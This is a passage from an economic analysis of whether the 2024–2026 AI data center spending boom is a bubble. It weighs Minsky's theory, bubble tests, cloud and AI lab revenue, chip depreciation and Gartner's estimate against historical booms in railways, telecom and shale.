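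Circular financing could make the race larger and more fragile. It lets a lab order computing power before it has the revenue to pay for it, and other investors can take the supplier's reported sales as evidence that demand is strong. Broadcom's backstop for Anthropic's racks has a similar effect.

### How good years make lenders careless

The American economist Hyman Minsky thought that long periods of calm make financial systems fragile. In *The Financial Instability Hypothesis* (1992), he sorted borrowers into three groups by what their income could cover. Suppose each borrower owes $100 million at 7 percent interest and would need to pay $24.4 million a year to clear the debt in five years.

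| Minsky's term | Yearly income | What the borrower can do |
|---|---|---|
| Hedge | $25 million | Pay the interest and repay the loan |
| Speculative | $10 million | Pay the $7 million of interest, but needs a new loan to repay the old one |
| Ponzi | $5 million | Pay only part of the interest, so the debt grows to $102 million after a year |

After a crisis, lenders insist on hedge borrowers. As years pass with few defaults, lenders accept smaller safety margins, and those who stay cautious lose business. More borrowers then depend on new loans or rising asset prices. Eventually a modest disappointment makes lenders refuse to refinance, and borrowers have to sell assets.

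Like the Austrian theory, Minsky's centers on credit, but it doesn't require a central bank to set interest rates too low. Lenders can become careless as easily when rates are 7 percent as when they are 2 percent. Minsky also disagreed with the Austrians about the remedy. He wanted the central bank to lend in a crisis and the government to run deficits that support incomes, so that borrowers could repay their debts without selling everything at once.

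The BIS found some evidence of looser lending in private credit. Direct lending funds, the main private credit lenders, have quadrupled their lending to AI and information technology companies in five years, to about 15 percent of their portfolios. These loans tend to be larger than loans to other industries, but the funds charge AI companies little more than other borrowers. Lenders would normally want better terms for taking larger risks on a single industry.

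Some AI companies are much closer to Minsky's fragile borrowers than others. Meta could cut back on building and pay its debts from advertising revenue, and Hyperion's SPV is a hedge borrower as long as Meta pays the rent. CoreWeave is more vulnerable because its leases outlast its customers' contracts.

In *Artificial Intelligence*, Wray (2026), who works in Minsky's tradition, compares the boom's fragile financing to the run-up to the 2008 financial crisis and expects a worse legacy than the dot-com bubble left. The comparison is reasonable for SPVs and heavily indebted neoclouds, but less so for the hyperscalers, which earn large profits outside AI. Wang and Chen also point out that the boom lacks the widespread household borrowing of a housing bubble. In January 2026, Aldasoro and colleagues judged the risks to financial stability moderate, but companies have borrowed much more since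 then.

Minsky's account doesn't explain the boom's first phase, when the hyperscalers paid mostly in cash, but it may explain how the boom has become more fragile since 2025. Even since then, lenders have not simply grown more relaxed, as the October sell-off in AI debt showed.

### Are investors expecting too much?

Investors may have paid too much for AI because they assumed that recent gains would continue. Pessimists don't always correct such a mistake, because betting against a share is risky when its price can double before it falls. Some professional investors would rather buy an overpriced share and try to sell it before the crash. High share prices then let companies raise money cheaply for capital spending.

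There are signs of such optimism. The BIS calculated that to justify the share prices of the largest companies, their long-term profit growth would have to be well above what large companies have usually achieved. By mid-2026, AI companies were receiving 87 percent of venture capital funding (Lichtenberg, 2026, *The central bank of central banks just released its flagship annual report*). But high hopes are excessive only if AI fails to meet them, so economists have looked for bubbles in the price data.

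In theory, a bubble leaves a pattern. If investors pay $10 more than a share's fundamental value, they must expect that $10 to grow as fast as their other investments, because it earns no dividends. At 10 percent a year, it would reach $26 after ten years and $67 after twenty. If fundamental value grows more slowly, the bubble becomes a larger part of the price, and the price rises at an accelerating rate. The standard tests estimate:

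price today = constant + δ × price yesterday + random change

If δ is 1, the price wanders without a pattern. If δ is greater than 1 for a sustained period, the price is explosive, which may be a sign of a bubble.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Technology Fundamentals and False Bubble Detection*, showed that a useful technology can produce the same pattern. They simulated share prices in a technology boom without a bubble, and a widely used test still reported a bubble at least 93 percent of the time. When they applied the test to the Nasdaq index from 1975 through 2025, it found an explosive episode from November 1999 to March 2000 but none during the AI boom. An earlier study by Basele and colleagues, by contrast, found explosive prices in both the Nasdaq and the shares of the largest technology companies.

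Chen and colleagues then removed the part of the price that productivity, patents and investment in information technology could explain. They again found no bubble in the Nasdaq between 2020 and 2025, though Tesla and Apple showed some signs of one. But if companies are building too many data centers, the excess counts as investment in information technology, so this method would treat some of the mistake as a reason for high share prices. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their result limits how large a bubble could be but doesn't prove there isn't one.

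Sarkar and Wells (2026), in *Is There an AI Bubble?*, designed a test that is less likely to mistake large price swings for a bubble. They also found no bubble in the Nasdaq from 2020 to 2026, but results for individual companies varied.

| Company | Explosive episode |
|---|---|
| Nvidia | November 2023 to September 2024 |
| TSMC | From September 2025, continuing when the data ended |
| Alphabet | From October 2025, continuing when the data ended |
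| Micron, a memory chip maker | From October 2025, continuing when the data ended |
| Microsoft, Amazon, Apple | No sustained episode |

Their test gives a false alarm about 10 percent of the time, so one false alarm among 12 companies would be unsurprising. It flagged six for the period from 2022 to 2026, including Broadcom and the software company Palantir, and that many would be hard to explain by chance. The evidence was strongest for Micron.

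It's less clear that all of these were bubbles. Sarkar and Wells see it as a strength that their dates match company news, such as Nvidia's surprisingly good results in November 2023. But a price that rises sharply after a company reports unexpected profits may do so for a good reason. Micron's shares rose as investors came to see its memory chips as a scarce part of AI systems, and that view could be a fad or an accurate judgment.

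The timing also makes it unlikely that a share bubble started the data center boom. The hyperscalers' capex took off in 2024, more than a year before Alphabet's episode began, and Microsoft and Amazon had no sustained episode. But the tests can't detect overoptimism among managers or in the prices of private companies. Wang and Chen conclude that AI is a real technological revolution with bubbles in some parts, and they worry most about private AI labs, start-ups with thin profits and speculative data center projects.

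### How the predictions differ

A reasonable bet, a race and overoptimism can all explain why companies spent so much of their own cash in 2024. Minsky's account and the Austrian theory depend on credit, so they fit the period since 2025 better. A bust would help distinguish between them, because they differ on what would cause it and how the economy would recover. Some of the recovery predictions below are inferences from each account's logic.

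| Account | Interest rates | Debt | When a bust begins | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Austrian malinvestment | Below the natural rate when the boom starts | Banks create much of the credit | When credit slows or rates rise, even if AI use is still growing | Workers and capital have to move to other industries, and rescues delay this |
| Reasonable bet | Any level, and rising if investors expect faster growth | Not necessary | After bad news about AI, at a time nobody can predict; share prices can also fall as AI spreads | Investors take losses, but useful data centers keep running |
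| Race | Any level, because companies spend heavily to keep up | Not necessary, but makes the bust deeper | When revenue disappoints or a major company fails | Surviving companies buy assets cheaply, and extra capacity waits for demand |
| Minsky | Any level, while lenders accept smaller safety margins | Grows throughout the boom and depends more on new loans | After a long calm, when lenders refuse to refinance | Slow while borrowers repay debt, faster with government and central bank support |
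| Overoptimism | Any level | Not necessary, but spreads the losses | When investors change their minds, perhaps without major news | Faster if companies paid in cash, slower if they borrowed |

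## Is there enough demand to pay for the data centers?

The five hyperscalers are on course to spend more than $800 billion on capex in 2026. That spending is a reasonable bet only if customers pay roughly $245 billion a year for the capacity it funds. The cloud companies are selling nearly all the capacity they can install, but much of the revenue comes from two AI labs that depend on investors.

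### What one year's capex has to earn

The $245 billion comes from scaling up the 200 MW campus, which costs $8.2 billion. It rests on these assumptions:

- The yearly capital charge is $1.58 billion, as calculated earlier for five-year chips, 30-year buildings and a 7 percent return.
- Running costs are $0.3 billion a year, about half of it for electricity at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour.
- A quarter of revenue goes to sales staff, software, research, taxes and any profit above the 7 percent return.

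revenue = (1.58 + 0.30) / (1 − 0.25) = $2.5 billion a year

With $800 billion, companies could build about 98 such campuses, which would need a total of $244 billion a year. The running costs and the final quarter are illustrative guesses, not any company's figures.

| Chip life | Return | Yearly revenue needed for $800 billion of capex |
|---|---|---|
| 6 years | 7% | $219 billion |
| 5 years | 7% | $244 billion |
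| 5 years | 12% | $283 billion |
| 3 years | 7% | $344 billion |
| 3 years | 12% | $384 billion |

The result is somewhat too high for AI alone, since Amazon's capital spending also covers robots and satellites (D'Innocenzio, 2026, *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*).

### What cloud customers are paying

The three largest cloud businesses are growing very quickly. Amazon (2026) reported $46.0 billion of quarterly revenue from its cloud division, Amazon Web Services (AWS). Microsoft disclosed quarterly revenue for its cloud platform, Azure, for the first time, and it had risen 48% to $33.2 billion (Bishop, 2026). Google Cloud's revenue more than doubled to $31 billion (Gerut, 2026).

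| | Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | Growth in a year | Annual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | $46.0 billion | 39% | $184 billion |
| Azure | $33.2 billion | 48% | $133 billion |
| Google Cloud | $30.7 billion | Over 100% | $123 billion |
| Total | $109.9 billion | | $440 billion |

Most of the $440 billion would exist without the boom, so the increase is more informative. The three businesses added at least $156 billion of annual revenue in a year. By the formula above, the roughly $400 billion that all five hyperscalers spent in 2025 needs to earn about $122 billion a year. On this rough comparison, the added revenue already exceeds what the 2025 capex needs to earn.

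Some of the new revenue came from ordinary computing, so the comparison overstates revenue from AI. But it leaves out Oracle's sales and whatever Meta and Google earn by using AI to sell more advertising.

The 2026 capex will be harder to pay for, because it requires another $244 billion of annual revenue. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, expects AWS to grow by more than 40 percent in both 2027 and 2028. If AWS grew by 40 percent, Azure by 50 percent and Google Cloud by 100 percent, together they would add about $263 billion over the next year, which would be just enough. If Google Cloud grew by only 50 percent, the total would be about $200 billion, too little to cover the 2026 capex. Capex of $1 trillion in 2027 would then require a further $305 billion.

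Profits look healthy too, with third-quarter operating margins of 39 percent at AWS and 36 percent at Google Cloud. But these margins overstate how profitable the boom is, because a company starts to depreciate a data center only when it opens. If the five companies depreciate their chips over six years, their 2026 capex will eventually add about $100 billion a year to their combined costs.

### Counting each dollar once

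Adding cloud revenue to the labs' revenue would count some of the same money twice. Suppose a user pays an AI lab $100, the lab pays a cloud company $60 of it for computing, and the cloud company pays a neocloud $20 for extra chips. The three companies report $180 of revenue, but only $100 has come from outside the industry. This kind of chain is common. Schmedders notes that Microsoft, a cloud company, supplied about two-thirds of the 2025 revenue of CoreWeave, a neocloud.

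The labs' own revenue is a better guide to what users pay. Epoch AI put Anthropic's annualized revenue at more than $47 billion in May 2026. OpenAI's was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly unchanged from two months earlier, according to *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (Fortune, December 2026).

The two labs' figures add up to nearly $100 billion, though they are from different dates and Anthropic has probably grown since May. The labs may also calculate their figures differently. *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Axios, October 2026) reports that Anthropic counts sales through cloud partners in full.

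The figures in *Follow the Money* (Newton, 2026) put the hyperscalers' AI capex at about $1.44 trillion for 2024 through 2026. Once everything is running, that investment will need about $440 billion a year in revenue. The two labs' customers pay less than a quarter of that. Other companies' AI products, better-targeted advertising and ordinary cloud customers can supply some of the rest.

For now, investors are filling part of the gap. OpenAI took in $10 billion in the third quarter and made an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion (*OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*, The Next Web, November 2026). The technology critic Ed Zitron says OpenAI and Anthropic raised more than $217 billion in nine months. In *Dead Money* (Zitron, 2026), he adds that most of it came from Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia, which makes the financing circular. He also cites analysts'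 estimates that the two labs account for more than 70 percent of the AI revenue of Amazon, Microsoft and Google.

The cloud companies' revenue is real, but it is a poor measure of what AI's users will pay, because a lab can spend investors' money on computing for several years as long as investors expect its sales to catch up. Sales might catch up, since Anthropic's grew about fivefold in the first five months of 2026. If the labs' combined revenue doubled twice more, it would reach about $400 billion.

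### How long do the chips stay useful?

All of these calculations depend on how long a chip can earn money. The hyperscalers have lengthened their estimates over the past few years. Microsoft, Alphabet and Oracle moved to about six years for servers, and Meta adopted five and a half in 2025. Amazon went to six years in 2024, then cut its estimate for some equipment back to five a year later because AI was changing quickly.

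Assuming that chips will last longer raises reported profit without bringing in any cash. If a company buys $30 billion of chips and spreads the cost over six years, it records an expense of $5 billion a year. If it spreads the cost over three years, the expense is $10 billion a year. If the company chooses six years but the chips become useless after three, it will have overstated its profit by $5 billion a year and will have to write off the remaining $15 billion at once.

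Michael Burry, the investor known for betting against American mortgages before the 2008 crisis, accused the hyperscalers of doing this in November 2025. He pointed out that Nvidia's product cycle is now two to three years, and estimated that the companies would understate depreciation by $176 billion from 2026 through 2028. By his figures, Oracle would overstate its 2028 profits by about 27 percent and Meta by about 21 percent.

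Nvidia replied in a memo to analysts that its customers depreciate its chips over four to six years because the chips last that long. It wrote that its A100 chip, released in 2020, was still running at high utilization and earning money. CoreWeave's chief executive, Michael Intrator, said that all of the company's A100s were booked. When one customer's contract for newer H100 chips ended, CoreWeave rented those chips out again at 95 percent of the original price.

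Burry relies too much on the release schedule, since a new chip doesn't make an old one stop working. On the 200 MW campus, each chip and its share of the cooling use about 2.4 kilowatts, which costs about 19 cents an hour. An owner who has already paid for the chip will keep running it as long as the rent covers electricity and other running costs. But at a site with no spare power, the owner may replace a chip that is still profitable so that a more efficient one can use its electricity.

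Nvidia's and CoreWeave's replies also have weaknesses, because both companies benefit if lenders believe that chips last, and their examples come from a shortage, when customers will take almost any chip. Data center companies bought far more chips in 2025 and 2026 than in 2020. Nobody will know until about 2030 whether those later chips can earn good money in their fifth year, when they will compete with several newer generations.

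If chips on the campus last three years instead of five, the yearly capital charge at 7 percent rises by about half, from $1.58 billion to $2.34 billion. The capital cost of running each chip rises from $2.14 to $3.18 an hour.

Even a chip that works for five years may not pay for itself if its rental price drops quickly. If rents stay constant, the campus's computing equipment has to earn $1.37 billion a year, after running costs, to repay its cost with interest over five years. If rents fall by 30 percent a year, it has to earn $2.35 billion in the first year. Burry and Nvidia could therefore both be partly right, since the chips may stay busy for six years but earn most of their money in the first three.

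### Do customers want more than the companies can supply?

Amazon and Microsoft say there is enough demand. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors that the company installs an AI chip about every 14 seconds (more than two million a year) and that customers take the capacity almost as fast. Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, also said that demand still exceeds supply, according to 格隆汇's *Azure业务猛增48%，微软发布“炸裂”业绩* (2026). Microsoft charged more for its best AI models than it had expected. It also spent less than planned in the quarter because outside suppliers delivered computing capacity late.

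Executives who are spending this much would probably say the same in a weaker market, so rents, utilization and order backlogs are useful checks.

Chip rents suggest a fairly tight market, but not a worsening shortage. Zitron reports that in September 2026 Jurien Timmer of the fund manager Fidelity described rental rates for H100s and A100s as "flat to down", which Zitron takes as a sign of weakness. But the H100 dates from 2022 and the A100 from 2020, and rents on old computing equipment normally fall as better equipment arrives. If rents are close to flat for chips that old, demand is still strong. The rates also leave out Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, which matter much more for the money spent since 2025.

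In January 2026, Carpinelli and colleagues found high utilization (the share of time that chips are in use) at existing data centers, and estimated that new ones would pay back their cost quickly at the prices of the time. Payback would take longer if prices fell as new capacity opened. On the 200 MW campus, the capital cost per hour of use rises from $2.38 to $3.57 if utilization falls from 90 to 60 percent.

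High utilization can also be misleading. If a lab rents a cluster for five years, the cloud company may count every chip as sold even when the lab leaves some idle. A hyperscaler with spare chips can run its own research on them, which keeps them in use without bringing in revenue.

Backlogs measure what customers have promised to pay in the future. AWS had a backlog of $578 billion, at least double that of a year earlier, according to Wallstreetcn's account of Amazon's earnings call. That is about three years of AWS revenue at the current rate. Microsoft's *FY27 Q1* results put its commercial backlog at $677 billion, up 73 percent, though this also includes software such as Microsoft 365. New commercial orders fell 12 percent, mainly because Microsoft had signed an unusually large Azure contract a year earlier.

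These contracts are good evidence that customers expect to need the capacity, but weaker evidence that they will be able to pay for it, since a lab may have to raise more money to meet its commitments. One of CoreWeave's loans also runs about 24 months longer than the average customer contract backing it.

Zitron instead attributes the shortage to a lack of electricity and finished buildings. He estimates that $200–300 billion of the chips Nvidia has sold since 2022 are in warehouses or waiting for power. He also cites a Morgan Stanley estimate that more than half of the AI servers sold from 2026 through 2028 might have nowhere to plug in. Customers can't rent chips that aren't running, so they would face a shortage even though he thinks companies have bought too many.

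The late deliveries at Microsoft fit this account. Leaving $250 billion of chips with a five-year life idle for a year would cost their owners about $50 billion in useful life, plus $17.5 billion in interest at 7 percent. But the warehouse figure is Zitron's own inference. AWS's growth has also sped up for six quarters in a row, which would be surprising if the industry couldn't get its chips running.

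His point about the two labs is stronger. A shortage is more likely to last if the demand comes from thousands of customers than if it comes from OpenAI and Anthropic. There is some evidence of wider demand. Fortune 500 companies spent nearly seven times as much as a year earlier on Bedrock, the Amazon service that runs AI models for customers. But many of them are paying for models from the same two labs, so having more customers does not make Amazon much less dependent on those labs.

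### When AI gets cheaper

The price of a given AI task tends to fall as chips and software improve. As in the race between the hyperscalers, the effect on revenue depends on elasticity, the percentage rise in use for each 1 percent cut in price. For a large price change, the usual formula is:

new revenue / old revenue = (new price / old price)^(1 − elasticity)

Suppose customers buy 100 units of AI work for $1 each, and the price falls to 25 cents.

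| Elasticity | Units sold | Revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 200 | $50 |
| 1 | 400 | $100 |
| 1.5 | 800 | $200 |

The same numbers show how many data centers the industry needs. If the price fell because each chip can do four times as much work, 800 units would require twice as many chips as before, and 200 units would require only half as many. Better chips could therefore leave data centers empty if people don't find enough new uses for the extra computing power.

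Amazon's figures suggest that demand is highly elastic. The volume of text that Bedrock processed, measured in tokens, grew nearly 17-fold in a year, while Fortune 500 companies' spending grew nearly sevenfold. If both figures applied to the same customers, the average price per token would have fallen by about 59 percent and the elasticity would be about 3.2.

That estimate is certainly too high. The two figures cover different customers, and the models also improved during the year, so companies would have used more even at the old price. A proper measure of elasticity would need data on how customers responded when the price of the same model changed.

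A growing market also doesn't protect every chip owner. If better software lowers the price, old chips can run that software too and do more work. But if better chips lower the price, the owner of an old chip has to charge the new price for the same output as before. In the last row of the table, industry revenue doubles, but an old chip earns only a quarter of what it used to.

### Gartner's $4.9 trillion gap

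In the most widely quoted pessimistic estimate, the research firm Gartner (2026) calculates that data center owners need $8.5 trillion of revenue through 2030 to cover their capex and financing costs and earn a 12 percent return. It forecasts revenue of at most $3.6 trillion, which leaves a gap of at least $4.9 trillion. Gartner expects AI companies to spend nearly $1 trillion on infrastructure in 2026 and another $6 trillion from 2027 through 2030 (Gibson, 2026, *$3,5trn of AI infrastructure spend risks being exposed to impairment*).

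The $8.5 trillion appears to include the full cost of everything built by the end of 2030. Requiring owners to recover all of that by then is too strict, because a data center that opens in 2030 can earn money for decades and its chips for several years. Suppose capex rises steadily from $0.5 trillion in 2025 to $1.8 trillion in 2030, for a total of $7.5 trillion, and each year's data centers open the year after. With five-year chips, a 12 percent return and the other costs assumed above, owners would need about $5.1 trillion by the end of 2030. The gap would be $1.5 trillion, less than a third of Gartner's. If chips lasted only three years, owners would need about $6.1 trillion, and the gap would be $2.5 trillion.

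Gartner's revenue forecast also depends on how much AI revenue reaches the data centers. *The AI boom is nearly $5 trillion short of paying for itself* (Hong, 2026) reports that Gartner assumes no more than 30 percent, because many companies that sell AI own little infrastructure. That implies total AI revenue of about $12 trillion through 2030. If half of it reached the data centers, they would get $6 trillion, enough to cover the $5.1 trillion.

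A 30 percent share seems low for the labs, whose largest cost is computing, and for Google, which owns both its models and its data centers. It is more plausible for a software company that adds a few AI features to an existing product. But $12 trillion is an ambitious forecast, given that the two leading labs together sell about $100 billion a year.

Forecasts of data center spending in 2030 alone range from $1.21 trillion to $3.8 trillion, mostly because forecasters count different things, according to Software Strategies Blog. By the formula used here, a year of spending at the low end would require about $370 billion in yearly revenue, and a year at the high end about $1.2 trillion.

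Gartner makes a stronger case about neoclouds, predicting that more than 80 percent of them will stop operating as independent companies by 2030. It expects spending on rented AI computing to grow from $66 billion in 2027 to $174 billion in 2030, too slowly for most providers to recover the cost of their chips before they have to replace them. Gartner must be defining this spending narrowly to get $66 billion, since Google Cloud alone added about $61 billion of annual revenue in the past year.

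Still, a hyperscaler can wait for demand to catch up while its other businesses cover its costs. Amazon's investment pushed its free cash flow to negative $42.4 billion over the past year, but its operations brought in $168.3 billion in cash. A neocloud with a few customers and large loans has much less time. One neocloud, CoreWeave, has some protection because Nvidia has agreed to buy its unsold computing capacity until 2032.

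## What happened in earlier investment booms?

The customers of OpenAI and Anthropic pay less than a quarter of what recent AI capex needs to earn. British railways faced a wider gap in 1845. According to *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets* (Odlyzko, 2010), they took in £6 million that year, while their investors were implicitly counting on about £60 million a year by 1850 or 1852. The railways took in £15 million in 1852.

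Many of those investors lost most of their money, but Britain used the lines for generations. American telecom companies around 2000 and shale oil producers in the 2010s also lost large sums on things that people kept using.

### British railways in the 1840s

Railway investors in the 1840s had reason to be optimistic, because investors in Britain's railway mania of the 1830s had made money. Odlyzko's *This time is different* (2010) compares that earlier boom, relative to the economy, to about $2 trillion of investment today. Forecasters known as traffic takers had estimated each line's revenue from existing traffic on roads and canals, and their estimates proved remarkably accurate. But their method did not account for competition between railways, so in the 1840s the forecasts for two lines could include the same passengers.

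Parliament approved 805 miles of new railway in 1844, 2,700 in 1845 and 4,538 in 1846. The whole network in 1845 was only about 2,400 miles long.

Nearly all the money came from individuals, including Charles Darwin and the Brontë sisters. They could pay for their shares in installments, which *Railway Mania*, a website on the episode, identifies as one cause of the excess. An investor might pay £5 up front for a £50 share. If the line's prospects improved and a fully paid share rose to £55, the £5 stake would double. If a fully paid share fell to £45, the stake would be worthless. Either way, the investor would still owe £45, which the company could demand whenever it needed money for construction.

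In October 1845, investors were already selling shares to meet these demands when news of the Irish potato blight arrived. The Bank of England then raised its interest rate by half a percentage point, and shares in the Great Western, the country's largest railway, were soon down 40 percent, according to the investment firm Winton (2018).

Construction continued for years after the crash in share prices. Spending peaked in 1847 at £44 million, almost as much as the national government's budget. Britain also had a wider financial crisis that year, which *Crisis Chronicles* (2015) traces mainly to failed harvests. The country had to import food and pay for it in gold, and the Bank of England raised rates and restricted lending to protect its reserves.

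Charlotte Brontë described her losses at the end of 1849. Her railway shares, originally sold at £50, had risen to £120 and then fallen to £20. Railway shares in general were then at their lowest point in the second half of the century.

The railway companies finished most of the lines they had started, because only a completed line would earn anything. They spent more on construction in 1850 than in any year before 1845. *The Railway Mania* (Odlyzko, 2012) found that the boom tripled the country's railway mileage, though the new lines cost more and earned less than investors had expected.

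Railway revenue did not reach £60 million until the 1870s, on a much larger network, and by 1905 it was £109 million. Enthusiasts in 1845 had expected 20,000 to 30,000 miles of railway by about 1850. The network peaked within that range, at about 24,000 miles, in the early 1920s, some 70 years after they had expected.

### American telecom, 1996–2002

The Telecommunications Act of 1996 opened the American phone market to more competition just as people were starting to use the internet. The phone company WorldCom promoted the claim that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days, but for most of the boom it was doubling about once a year. Over five years, yearly doubling multiplies traffic by 32, while doubling every 100 days multiplies it by more than 300,000.

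Telecom companies raised their capital spending to $120 billion in 2000, and the new long-distance fiber networks alone cost roughly $100 billion. The economics writer Noah Smith points out in Asia Times that the companies borrowed mainly by selling bonds and relatively little from banks.

Equipment makers also lent money to their customers, much as chipmakers now fund AI labs. Lucent had promised about $8 billion of such financing by 2000. Winstar used Lucent's loans to buy Lucent equipment and went bankrupt in April 2001.

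Several carriers had laid fiber along the same routes, and prices collapsed when they all tried to sell it. Share prices fell from March 2000, and weaker companies could no longer sell new bonds to pay off old ones. WorldCom, which had hidden its losses with accounting fraud, filed for bankruptcy in July 2002, the largest American bankruptcy up to that time. Most of its bondholders recovered about 36 cents on the dollar.

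In 2002 the research firm TeleGeography estimated that only 2.7 percent of installed fiber was in use, but that figure exaggerates the waste. Most of the cost of a fiber route is in digging the trench and securing the right to dig it, so companies sensibly put in far more strands than they needed at first. New equipment had also greatly increased how much data each strand could carry.

The prices buyers paid for failed networks are better evidence of how much investors lost. One network in the table belonged to Tyco, which had not gone bankrupt but wanted to get rid of it.

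| Network | Buyer | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Winstar | IDT, an American phone company (2001) | $42.5 million |
| Williams Communications | Leucadia, an American investment company (2002) | $330 million for 44% |
| Global Crossing | ST Telemedia, a Singaporean telecom investor (2003) | $250 million for 61.5% |
| Tyco's undersea cables | VSNL, an Indian phone company (2004) | $130 million |

Global Crossing listed $22 billion of assets when it went bankrupt, and the sale valued all its shares at about $407 million. VSNL bought Tyco's cables for about 4% of the roughly $3 billion they had cost.

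The new owners had little debt to repay, so they could charge much less. According to William Norton, a specialist in how networks connect, the monthly price American companies paid for each megabit per second of internet capacity fell from about $1,200 in 1998 to $120 in 2003 and $5 in 2010. YouTube, which launched in 2005, and Netflix's film streaming, which began in 2007, would have been far more expensive to run at 1998 prices.

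In Norton's data, prices fell by about 37 percent a year from 1998 to 2003 and at about the same rate from 2003 to 2010, long after the bankruptcies. Better equipment was lowering the cost of moving data throughout, so the crash was not the only cause of the decline. Demand took a decade or more to absorb the spare fiber, and some strands probably never carried any traffic.

### American shale, 2010–2020

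Shale producers had a new method that combined horizontal drilling with hydraulic fracturing, which uses high-pressure fluid to crack rock and release oil and gas. Oil prices were also high, usually between $80 and $110 a barrel from 2011 to mid-2014.

The producers spent more on drilling than their wells brought in. They covered the difference by selling shares and high-yield bonds and by borrowing from banks against the oil still in the ground. Economists at the BIS found that the debt of oil and gas companies worldwide grew from about $1 trillion in 2006 to $2.5 trillion in 2014.

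American production helped create a surplus of oil, and in November 2014 the oil exporters' group OPEC decided not to cut its output. The American oil price fell from over $100 a barrel in June 2014 to about $26 in February 2016. Producers cut the number of active oil rigs from about 1,600 to just over 300. Investors came back when prices recovered, then lost money again when the pandemic cut demand in 2020.

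The accounting firm Deloitte estimated in 2020 that the US shale industry had spent $300 billion more than it earned since 2010, written off over $450 billion of investment, and had more than 190 bankruptcies.

When oil companies went bankrupt, new owners or former lenders kept most of the wells running, because pumping oil from an existing well costs relatively little. American crude output rose from 5.5 million barrels a day in 2010 to 12.3 million in 2019.

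Producers could sell shale oil immediately, unlike much of the fiber. But output from a typical shale well falls by well over half in the first year, so they had to keep drilling just to maintain production. The boom's more lasting products were pipelines and cheaper ways to drill.

### Did cheap money come first?

Austrian theory predicts cheap credit at the start of a boom and tighter credit at the end. The central bank's interest rate is a rough guide to both.

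| Boom | Central bank's rate as the boom took off | Main source of money | Rate when the bust began |
|---|---|---|---|
| British railways | 2.5%, the lowest on record at the time | Individuals | 3% |
| American telecom | 4.75–5.5% | Bonds and shares | 6.5% |
| American shale | 0–0.25% | Bonds, bank loans and shares | 0–0.25% |
| AI data centers | 4.25–5.5% (2023–2024) | Cash flow, then bonds | – |

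The railway boom supports the Austrian theory best, because interest rates were low beforehand and a rate increase helped set off the crash. But Mises blamed credit created by banks, so the case is weaker if investors mostly used their own savings. Some investors borrowed to buy shares, but nobody has good figures for how much they borrowed.

The start of the telecom boom doesn't fit the Austrian theory well, because real interest rates were high. When the US Treasury first sold ten-year inflation-protected bonds in January 1997, they yielded about 3.4 percent above inflation, more than they do now. An Austrian economist could point instead to the money supply, which grew by about 8 percent in 1998, or to the Federal Reserve's rate cuts late that year. Both may have prolonged a boom that was already under way.

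Of these booms, shale had the lowest interest rates, which probably did encourage investors to buy risky oil bonds. But the 2014 bust began while the Federal Reserve's rate was still near zero. Lenders pulled back after the oil price fell, so oversupply seems to explain the bust better than a credit squeeze does.

Cheap money came before two of the three booms, but investors overbuilt disastrously in telecom without it. Interest rates at the start of the AI boom were much like those of the telecom boom. The European Central Bank has also compared AI with the dot-com years, warning in November 2026 that a wave of large share offerings could be a sign of late-cycle exuberance, according to Euronews' *ECB draws parallels between AI boom and dotcom bubble* (2026).

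### Which booms end in a financial crisis?

Three cases are too few to establish how much debt matters, but Moritz Schularick and Alan Taylor studied a larger sample of 14 developed countries from 1870 to 2008, including 79 banking crises. When inflation-adjusted bank lending grew 7 percentage points a year faster than usual for five years, the chance of a crisis in the next year rose by about 2.8 percentage points. That is a large increase from the usual chance of just under 4 percent, but most years that followed a lending boom still passed without a crisis.

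Their model is useful but far from reliable. Given a year when a crisis began and an ordinary year, it would rate the crisis year as riskier about 72 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for random guessing.

Schularick and Taylor also tried using growth in the money supply to predict crises. Before the Second World War, this worked almost as well as using lending, but it worked less well afterward because banks began funding more of their loans by borrowing in financial markets instead of taking deposits. This supports the Austrian concern with credit but undermines Mises's advice to watch the supply of bank-created money.

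The type of asset matters too. *Bubbles, Credit, and Their Consequences* (Jordà, Schularick and Taylor, 2016) compares recessions in 17 advanced economies since 1870, excluding the 2008 crisis. It defines a bubble as an unusually large rise in share or house prices followed by a fall of at least 15 percent.

| Recession | Output per person after one year | After five years |
|---|---|---|
| No bubble | Down 1% | Up 7% |
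| Share bubble | Down 2% | Up 4% |
| Housing bubble with rapid credit growth | Deeper fall than in a normal recession | Still below its starting level |

How fast credit had grown made little difference after a share bubble. This is fairly reassuring about a crash in AI shares, but less so about data centers, which are commercial property that owners often buy with borrowed money. The study has no separate category for them.

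*Credit Allocation and Macroeconomic Fluctuations* (Müller and Verner, 2023) compares credit booms by who borrowed, using data on 117 countries from 1940 onward. It separates industries that mostly sell at home, such as construction and restaurants, from those that can export, such as manufacturing. Five years after a credit boom began, GDP was 6 percentage points lower if the loans had favored households and home-market industries than if they had favored exporters. Lending to exporters did not make a banking crisis more likely.

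Müller and Verner put construction, real estate and communications in the home-market group, so most loans for data centers would count as the dangerous kind. The label fits poorly because a data center in Ohio can serve customers in Japan, but part of their explanation applies to AI. Home-market companies tend to be small and to borrow against property, with real estate securing 36 percent of their loans, compared with 19 percent for exporters. Hyperscalers don't fit this description, but an SPV that owns one campus similarly depends on the value of a building.

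Many credit booms end without a crisis. Gorton and Ordonez (2020), in *Good Booms, Bad Booms*, found that booms generally start with a rise in productivity growth, which fades faster in booms that end in a crisis. They studied 34 countries from 1960 to 2010 and counted a boom when credit had grown faster than GDP for at least three years in a row, according to their summary for VoxEU.

In their model, lenders don't inspect collateral closely while most projects are productive. When productivity drops, inspection becomes worthwhile, lenders discover which collateral is bad, and credit dries up suddenly. By this account, the AI boom is more likely to end well if the technology keeps raising productivity for years, which is still uncertain.

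The most worrying result for AI comes from a study of 42 countries from 1950 to 2016 by Robin Greenwood of Harvard Business School and colleagues. When credit and asset prices had both risen very quickly over three years, a crisis followed within the next three years about 40 percent of the time, compared with 7 percent in normal times. This held for both business borrowing combined with high share prices and household borrowing combined with high house prices. Greenwood told Harvard Magazine that credit growth alone misses many crises and predicts others that never happen.

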